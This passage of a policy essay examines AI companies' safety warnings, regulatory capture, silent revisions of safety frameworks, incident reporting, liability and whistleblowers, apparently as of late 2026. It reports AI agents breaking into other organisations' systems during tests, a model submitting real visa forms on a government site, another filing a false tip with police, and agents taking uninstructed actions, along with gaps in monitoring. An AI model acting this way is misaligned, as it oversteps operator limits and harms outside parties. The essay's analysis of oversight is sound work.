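A warning can also serve a company by making customers who believe it more likely to buy. A prediction that AI will replace half of entry-level office workers is close to a sales pitch, because it tells employers that the product can do their staff's work. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. It could hardly earn that much unless AI did a large share of the world's paid work. A warning that the company's agents might ignore instructions and attack strangers' computers is much less likely to attract customers, since they could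 end up in court.

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In Sacks's version, frightened lawmakers pass rules that large developers can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as copyright, surveillance and low pay. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several versions of this argument. In one, companies appear to welcome regulation while escaping rules on ordinary products that pose no risk of extinction. The paper also warns that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests.

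A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar charge, arguing that the image of an all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the warnings bring too much regulation. Both complaints could be partly right if companies wanted strict rules for their rivals and weak ones for themselves. The evidence for that would have to come from the rules the companies ask for.

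### Bootleggers and Baptists

VandeHei and Allen find the companies' pleas striking because most businesses have fought limits on competition since capitalism began. "Maybe we should believe them," they conclude. The economist Bruce Yandle would have been more skeptical. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) traces businesses' requests for regulation that benefits them back to the weavers of medieval London, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London standard.

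Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. But many of them already knew it, and some of the affected companies were even afraid that he would get rid of expensive rules.

He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think people shouldn't drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close that day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the law passed. The Baptists supply a reason politicians can give in public.

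The Baptists in this story are sincere, and the bootleggers' profits don't change that. Nor do those profits settle whether the law is good, which depends on how much harm Sunday drinking does and how much of that harm the law prevents.

In AI policy, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute resemble the Baptists, and large developers could be the bootleggers. The comparison has limits, because the ban on superintelligence that MIRI wants would shut down much of the large developers' business too. A developer seeking protection from competition might repeat MIRI's warnings but would not support its policy. One person can also have both motives, since an engineer at Anthropic may be frightened of AI and own shares in the company.

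The opponents of regulation form a similar coalition. Some believe in free markets on principle, while others, such as a16z, have invested in companies that would have to pay for compliance. Sacks is a venture capitalist. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit his accusation as well as Amodei's warning.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "crude". The theory explains why two groups might support the same rule, but not how to tell which group a speaker belongs to.

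### Signs of sincerity

An action helps to separate sincere companies from strategic ones only if one kind is more likely to take it. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be either, and then it delays a model, citing safety. If 60 per cent of sincere companies would delay but only 20 per cent of strategic ones would, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If half of the strategic companies would also delay, perhaps because their models weren't ready, the chance rises only to about 55 per cent.

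A warning is harder to see as marketing if it was made before the speaker had anything to sell. Amodei says he worked on the risks of AI as early as 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. That year, he and Clark also described the boat that drove in circles collecting points. They both worked at OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with no commercial product.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes the same argument about Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of using fear to get ahead in the AI race. The donation is good evidence that he did not invent the worry for that purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about his later motives. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest training runs while he was setting up his own AI company.

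Amodei's early work has the same limit. Despite his fear of the technology, he later helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he now runs a company that sells shares to investors.

The commercial sacrifices companies make for safety are better evidence about whether their warnings serve them today. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Claude, and won most of the early public attention. If Amodei's account is right, the delay was expensive. According to Kahn (2026), Anthropic more recently postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

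OpenAI's pause is the weakest of these examples. By then the company faced angry politicians and possible lawsuits, so even entirely cynical managers might have paused for two weeks. The other examples depend largely on Anthropic's own account, because outsiders can't see when a model would otherwise have been ready.

Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, because its rivals find it harder to catch up, but it gives up part of its lead if it slows down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, though the call got far more attention.

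Axios reported in November 2026 that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. VandeHei and Allen say Amodei's essay later confirmed part of this report. Staff with shares stand to lose money if their employer can't sell its best product, so the belief runs against their financial interest. According to Stan, staff at Google and Meta also signed the July letter asking for a way to slow AI, so the worry extends beyond the two companies that talk about it most.

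The employees' warnings call for caution. People who already fear AI may choose to work at a company known for safety, so their numbers partly reflect whom Anthropic attracts. Calling a product "too powerful to release" also flatters it, so the warnings may help Anthropic's marketing even if the employees are honest.

People with no product to sell share the fear. Price names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, and stresses that many leading academics are worried. They could be wrong, and some have known the companies' founders for years, so their agreement isn't fully independent. But anyone who claims the companies invented the danger to raise money has to explain why professors believe in it, and why MIRI wants to stop those companies from building ever more capable AI.

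The evidence suggests that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere, and it is stronger for Anthropic's leaders than for Musk. Their sincerity doesn't mean that their companies will ask for rules that serve the public.

### The rules the companies ask for

A frightened developer and one that wanted protection might both support "regulation", but they would want different clauses.

| Clause | A developer that mainly feared AI | A developer that mainly wanted protection | The companies' record |
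|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms with harmless models | Would exempt them | Would include them | Amodei supported California's SB 53, which spares them most duties; Anthropic's later draft had a much lower computing threshold |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | Would allow them | Would limit them | OpenAI supported the Illinois liability shield; Anthropic opposed it |
| Choice of auditor | Would leave it to someone else | Would make it itself | Six companies signed an accord that lets them choose |

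The record is mixed and differs between companies. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. But Sacks can point to Anthropic's draft bill, which apparently would have covered start-ups that California regulates only lightly.

Zephyr Teachout's complaint that developers also want federal law to override state laws is harder to assess, because a company might want a single federal law either to avoid the nuisance of fifty state laws or because it expects Congress to be more lenient. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

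That is a good principle, but the framework doesn't fully meet it. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious security incident, as in California, while New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours. If Congress adopted the framework and overrode state laws, it would weaken the reporting duty in those two states. The framework is stricter than the Illinois law on auditors, though, because it proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

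The companies' most suspicious request is for relief from antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver so that American developers can coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The request is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. If Amodei is right that a company that slows down alone will fall behind, then a sincere developer needs an agreement among rivals, but the same agreement would also serve a cartel. If four developers agreed to postpone their next models by six months, each would save billions on computing, none would lose customers to the others, and all could keep charging for older models that would otherwise have become cheap.

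We could learn more about developers' motives from the terms they would accept for an antitrust waiver than from their request for one. The waiver could let them agree on how long to test a dangerous model but bar them from discussing prices, customers or release dates for harmless products. It could also require a government official to attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed. A company that wanted only safety would lose little by accepting these conditions, so a refusal would be strong evidence that it had other motives.

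### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction charge is partly a testable claim about how audiences react. The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one study, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

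Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

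If the distraction charge were right, people who had just read about extinction would have cared less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
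|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The correction for multiple comparisons matters because the three studies tested 69 hypotheses in total. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance alone.

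One result favours the distraction charge. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, the change was small and in the opposite direction. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

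Other research on public opinion has reached similar conclusions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and they found that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Talking about extinction would therefore be a poor way for a company to distract the public from those subjects.

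Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't rule out a narrower version of the charge, that existential risk takes up time lawmakers would otherwise spend on present harms. A survey participant can give every danger a high rating, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Reading five headlines also isn't much like hearing the same warning for years from the heads of the largest AI companies.

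California offers some evidence on whether concern about catastrophic risk distracts legislators from other harms. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, as people who make the distraction charge would expect. But in the same 2025 session, the legislature also passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that addresses suicide risk and the protection of children.

### What a motive can show

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings, which he calls "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. If they believe their products could do enormous harm, he says, they should stop building them at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while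 less cautious carmakers exist.

Newport leaves out Amodei's position, that a careful company can reduce the danger by taking part in AI development. That position may be wrong, but someone can hold it sincerely. Newport's Ford example also counts against his argument. If Ford did publish such a report, the authorities would inspect its trucks and then other carmakers' trucks. Nobody would take the cynicism of Ford's announcement as evidence that the trucks were safe.

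Price makes this point with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials were scornful, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. The seals would still have failed if the engineers had spoken up only to protect themselves from blame.

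Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He is right that *Nature* couldn't dismiss the danger by questioning people's motives. But his principle shows only that a danger deserves investigation, not that a waiting period, a licence or any other particular rule would reduce it.

A speaker's motives matter when the only evidence for a claim is the speaker's word. If Amodei says an unreleased model is dangerous and nobody outside Anthropic can examine it, his interest in impressing investors is a reason to believe him less. There is less reason to doubt METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack, because its team examined the agents' records itself. The remedy for a doubtful warning is to let outsiders check it, which would also expose a company that was exaggerating.

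Motives matter even more when a company proposes rules. Someone has to decide how large a developer must be before the law applies, which incidents it must report and who may inspect it. Even when the danger is real, many answers are defensible, and a company can propose the ones that benefit it without lying. Sincerity is little protection against this, because people easily persuade themselves that what suits them is also safe.

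Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still asks why he should set the industry's pace. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) likewise wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Lawmakers can't exclude the companies, since nobody else knows as much about how the models fail. But they can hear Anthropic's evidence about how an agent escaped, take advice from people who own no shares in the company, and decide for themselves which companies the law should cover.

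## Whether companies tell the truth when they must answer for it

Lawmakers who take evidence from AI companies need to know how far they can trust it. A developer can mislead the public without saying anything false, for example by changing a promise without announcing it or by never looking for problems.

### Promises that change

California's SB 53 holds each large developer to its own safety framework, so revisions to that framework matter. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company said about its revisions in a changelog, a marked-up copy or a blog post. Zhu went through twelve revisions one commitment at a time and asked, for each change, whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

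The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to such things as a threshold, who must act or how binding the promise is. Readers could identify 140 from what the company said. For another 134, the company mentioned only the general kind of commitment, as when it reports in a changelog that safeguard requirements have become less prescriptive. The companies didn't mention the other 118 at all. The table shows the most recent revision that Zhu traced in this way for six of the companies.

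| Revision | Material changes | Clearly announced | Mentioned vaguely | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No account published | – | – |

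Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. In the next version, OpenAI made this optional and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that speeds up research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

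Companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere three-quarters of the existing commitments that they changed. They didn't clearly announce 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. But they also added 173 new commitments, so their frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall, and some of the old commitments may have deserved to be dropped. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately hiding changes, since the people who write a changelog may just be proudest of what they have added.

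The study's main weakness is that AI models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, did much of the classification, and no human independently checked Zhu's decisions. In a sample of fifty commitments, classifications by two other Claude models matched Zhu's 94 per cent of the time on whether the company had pointed to a change, but only 76 per cent of the time when the task also included separating clear announcements from vague ones. The finding that companies failed to mention 30 per cent of changes is therefore more reliable than the finding that they failed to announce 64 per cent clearly.

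SB 53 requires a company to publish its reasons for a material change, but the company can explain the general idea and leave readers to find the details themselves. Clear announcements were no more common in revisions made after the law took effect, though Zhu had only eight revisions to compare. Companies could fix this by publishing a redline, which marks every deletion and insertion and which any word processor can produce. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

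### Promises and performance

A company can announce every change to its promises and still break them. Researchers who have tried to measure whether companies keep their promises have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish.

Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies against a detailed rubric, counting only behaviour they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven scoring zero.

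A company that scores zero might still guard its weights well and keep the details secret from thieves. The public can't tell that company from one that did nothing, so only an auditor with inside access could check whether a company kept its promise to protect its weights.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall is due to new questions and new companies in the 2025 edition, but Zhu also cites the index as evidence that transparency has declined after an early improvement. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can answer most of the questions, though IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and so has less to keep secret.

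In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades for their conduct as well as their disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. Because the grades depend on the experts' opinions and the Institute campaigns for stricter rules, they are best read as informed criticism.

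A promise that includes a number is easier to test. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to that share. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked this from published documents, which is a good argument for Brundage and colleagues' proposal that auditors examine how a company divides its computing power.

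SB 53 has made some broken promises illegal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

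The Midas Project can't take this claim to court, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. The dispute shows how a company can gain from writing its own rules vaguely. If OpenAI's framework had stated plainly when the safeguards applied, it would be clear whether the company was in breach.

### Incidents found months late

Reporting incidents tests a company's honesty more than publishing a framework does, because it means volunteering embarrassing information that outsiders may never discover. Anthropic faced this test repeatedly in 2026, and did well in some respects and badly in others.

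After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. It announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems in three cases, but the agents had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth case in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

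On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report on less serious behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the cases involved websites run by federal, state and local governments. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. Twenty times, when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead.

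Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*).

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
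|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a cybersecurity test | January | August | By 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |

Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay. Most of it came before Anthropic knew about the false tip, which went unnoticed for about ten weeks. The company then took perhaps a week or two to tell the police. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it notified them on 7 October. Officials had processed none of the visa applications, but a false tip can send detectives after an innocent person, and ten weeks is long enough for that to happen.

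The White House's AI task force responded on the day Anthropic published its report, saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The requirement applies to every AI company, and the task force called it "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, which includes no penalty and no explanation of how the government would enforce the requirement.

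An order to report immediately would have saved at most a week or two in the Philadelphia case. The reporting deadlines in California's law have the same weakness, because they run from when the company discovers the incident, and so never begin for a developer that never searches its transcripts. The rule even favours such a developer, since Anthropic angered the government by searching hundreds of millions of records and publishing what it found. A better rule would require developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly, and would set the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

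In mid-October, three federal agencies published guidance that is more useful than the order. Hoefer explains that it covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so exceeds the limits its operator set. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify, whereas California's definition mostly covers deaths and injuries. The guidance also encourages companies to share near-misses, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and find the root cause of an incident before they restart a system. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company that would rather not know about its incidents can ignore it.

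Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, saying that they had asked it not to and that naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. The public learned that the State Department and the Philadelphia police were among them because officials at both confirmed it. An incident report that only the developer writes will usually leave out something that the people affected could add.

### Why a lawyer might advise silence

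Anything in a frank incident report can help somebody sue the company. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." A plaintiff in a product case often has to show that the company could have foreseen the danger, and can ask for punitive damages if the company knew about it and sold the product anyway. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have spent years saying publicly that their products are dangerous. VandeHei and Allen expect the companies' lawyers to push hard for fewer such warnings, and call that the rational legal move.

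Speeches are probably a smaller part of the problem than internal documents. A general warning that AI could escape human control is weak evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in July, whereas an internal message reporting that nobody is monitoring the test agents would be strong evidence. The documents most useful to a plaintiff are therefore the ones engineers most need to prevent the next accident.

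Silence also carries legal risk, because a company that knows about a danger and doesn't warn its customers can lose a product liability case for that reason. VandeHei and Allen add that the developers' lawyers will argue that their clients spoke openly about dangers and worked hard to reduce them, which might impress a jury. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so a company can fix its monitoring without admitting fault. But that protection often doesn't cover the investigation that showed what needed fixing.

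*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), a study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods based on dozens of interviews, found that companies often let lawyers direct the investigation of a data breach because communications with a lawyer can stay out of court. To protect that secrecy, the lawyers sometimes tell investigators not to write a report, or keep the findings from the company's own security staff. As a result, the victims' lawyers get less evidence and the company learns less about how the thieves got in. AI developers haven't yet shown this pattern as clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts in 2026, though before any court had made them pay for an incident of this kind.

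Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. If it reports the incident, it expects to pay $50 million in claims. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost $200 million because a cover-up angers juries and customers. The expected cost of silence is therefore $20 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million hardly changes this. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the law has to lower the cost of reporting, raise the cost of concealment or make exposure more likely.

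### What aviation does with its mistakes

Aviation makes it easier to report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nothing ensured that the warning reached other airlines.

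The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, promises not to use the reports against the people who wrote them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally escape a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

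When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates to prevent the next crash. It can't fine anyone, and by law nobody may use its report on the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue and use the facts that investigators collected, such as measurements of the wreckage, but they have to persuade the court themselves about who was at fault. Airlines and manufacturers can therefore help investigators understand a crash, knowing that plaintiffs can't use the report's conclusions against them.

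The separation between facts and conclusions would also work well for AI. A law could keep a developer's own analysis of what went wrong out of court while giving victims full access to the logs of what its agents did. The logs would have to be tamper-resistant, like those in the federal guidance, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. An airliner crash leaves wreckage that anyone can find, but an agent that breaks into a computer may leave its only clear trail on its developer's servers. If the law kept the logs out of court too, victims might have no evidence.

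Anonymity would carry over less well from aviation to AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or service aircraft in the United States, so a report without a name could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies could have written a report about a thousand frontier agents sharing a message board, and any expert would guess which one did. The law would have to protect AI reports, since removing names wouldn't achieve much.

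The two industries also protect different parties. Aviation's system mainly protects the individual who made the mistake, who may be the only one to know about it and who would have died if the near-miss had been slightly worse. An AI version would start by preventing OpenAI from punishing the engineer who forgot to switch on the monitoring for reporting the mistake. Shielding a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is harder to justify. But if the shield covered only near-misses and prompt reports, victims would lose little, because a near-miss has no victims and a late report would lose the protection.

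In the example of the hidden incident, suppose most of the claims would have come from the protected analysis, and the company now expects to pay only $15 million if it reports. Reporting then costs less than staying silent. The victims receive less than they would have if the company had reported without the protection, but without the protection it wouldn't have reported.

### When having to explain improves judgement

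Even when no lawyers are involved, people who must justify themselves don't always become more honest or careful. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this question in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically.

Accountability works best when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, want an accurate judgement, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reach the decision than about how it turns out. People shouldn't know the audience's opinion in advance, because they tend to move towards it to save themselves thought. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

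A Senate hearing after a disaster meets almost none of these conditions. The executives made their decisions months earlier, they know roughly what each senator thinks, and everybody has seen the result. We would expect defensive answers, given Lerner and Tetlock's findings. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI what had gone wrong before the Hugging Face attack, the company mostly pointed to material already published, though legal advice could explain that as well as psychology could.

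An evaluator who works inside the company comes much closer to the right conditions. Suppose the managers of a test know on Monday that on Friday they must explain to her why they have left the monitoring off. They don't know what she will think of their reasons, and they still have time to turn it on. If she asked only after it was too late to do so, they could only give an excuse.

One of the experiments compared judging people on how they decide with judging them on the outcome. Simonson and Staw (1992) had people invest in a product, told them it was doing badly and let them invest again. Many put still more into it, as though to prove they had been right. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided did this less than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a training run and then sees alarming test results faces the same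 temptation.

Judging the process also suits AI because its worst accidents are rare, so a careless company will usually have the same clean record as a careful one. A forum that asks whether staff read the warnings and ran the monitoring can tell the two apart, and can treat a careful company fairly after bad luck.

Companies may produce impressive paperwork for a process that doesn't work. An inspector can reduce this risk by testing the process. She might secretly plant a staged incident in a company's logs, such as an agent submitting a form on a government website, and time how long the company takes to notice. If it took ten weeks, the process would be inadequate, however good the written procedures were.

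Most of the experiments tested individuals, often students, with little at stake. A corporation has lawyers and shareholders, and each of its departments has blame to avoid, so the effects could be weaker or stronger there. The research is still a good reason to ask questions early, but it is weaker evidence about exactly who should ask them.

### Employees who speak

Employees often know what a company has left out of its reports. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers, who cite the New York Times, add that the executives said the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention those warnings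 in its 31 August reply to Casar.

If this account is right, managers knew about the gap and chose to accept it, which matters more than anything METR learned about the agents' motives. The public learned of the account from journalists rather than from OpenAI or the investigators it invited.

In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to cancel former employees' shares if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

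SB 53 protects staff who manage critical risks when they report concerns to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power over the matter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the people who use it. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. In some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act, it also protects people who go to the press.

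Neither the state's general whistleblower law nor SB 53 was written with outside safety groups in mind, though METR and Redwood Research knew far more about OpenAI's agents than most officials did. That gap mattered in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company described a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers'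 personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, he followed the rules as they stood while OpenAI was still working them out. Balesni was working with other companies on a shared promise to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says board members and senior executives knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

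In Wang's case, by contrast, an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press.

The two accounts don't settle whether the former staff or OpenAI is right. The former staff's account is specific, but they have every reason to present themselves well. OpenAI's is vague, though an employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public. A company needs to protect its secrets, and staff who set messages to disappear make it harder to check what they shared.

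The firings can discourage other employees either way. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI must guess where the line is. A cautious engineer would then tell the next outside investigator as little as possible. That would damage inquiries like METR's, which depended on staff speaking freely. OpenAI has promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Korbak and colleagues ask it to keep that promise and to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety groups.

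The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Any company would find a promise that broad hard to keep, since almost anything about a frontier model could count as safety information. A narrower law could protect employees who give such information to an evaluator that the company or the state has approved and that has a duty to keep trade secrets. This protection would also give the developer more reason to report the hidden incident. If it raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 30 per cent, hiding the incident would cost the company an expected $60 million, and it would do better to report it, even without protection from lawsuits.

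## Whether liability prevents disasters

Supporters of liability expect the threat of lawsuits to reduce accidents, but it can lead companies to hide them. By early December 2026, no court had made a developer pay for harm caused by its AI agents, so the AI cases mostly show what plaintiffs can ask for. Better evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from medicine, driving and nuclear power.

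### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026 under two laws. One lets public officials stop a public nuisance, roughly an activity that endangers or disrupts a whole community. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI broke this second law by assuring the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

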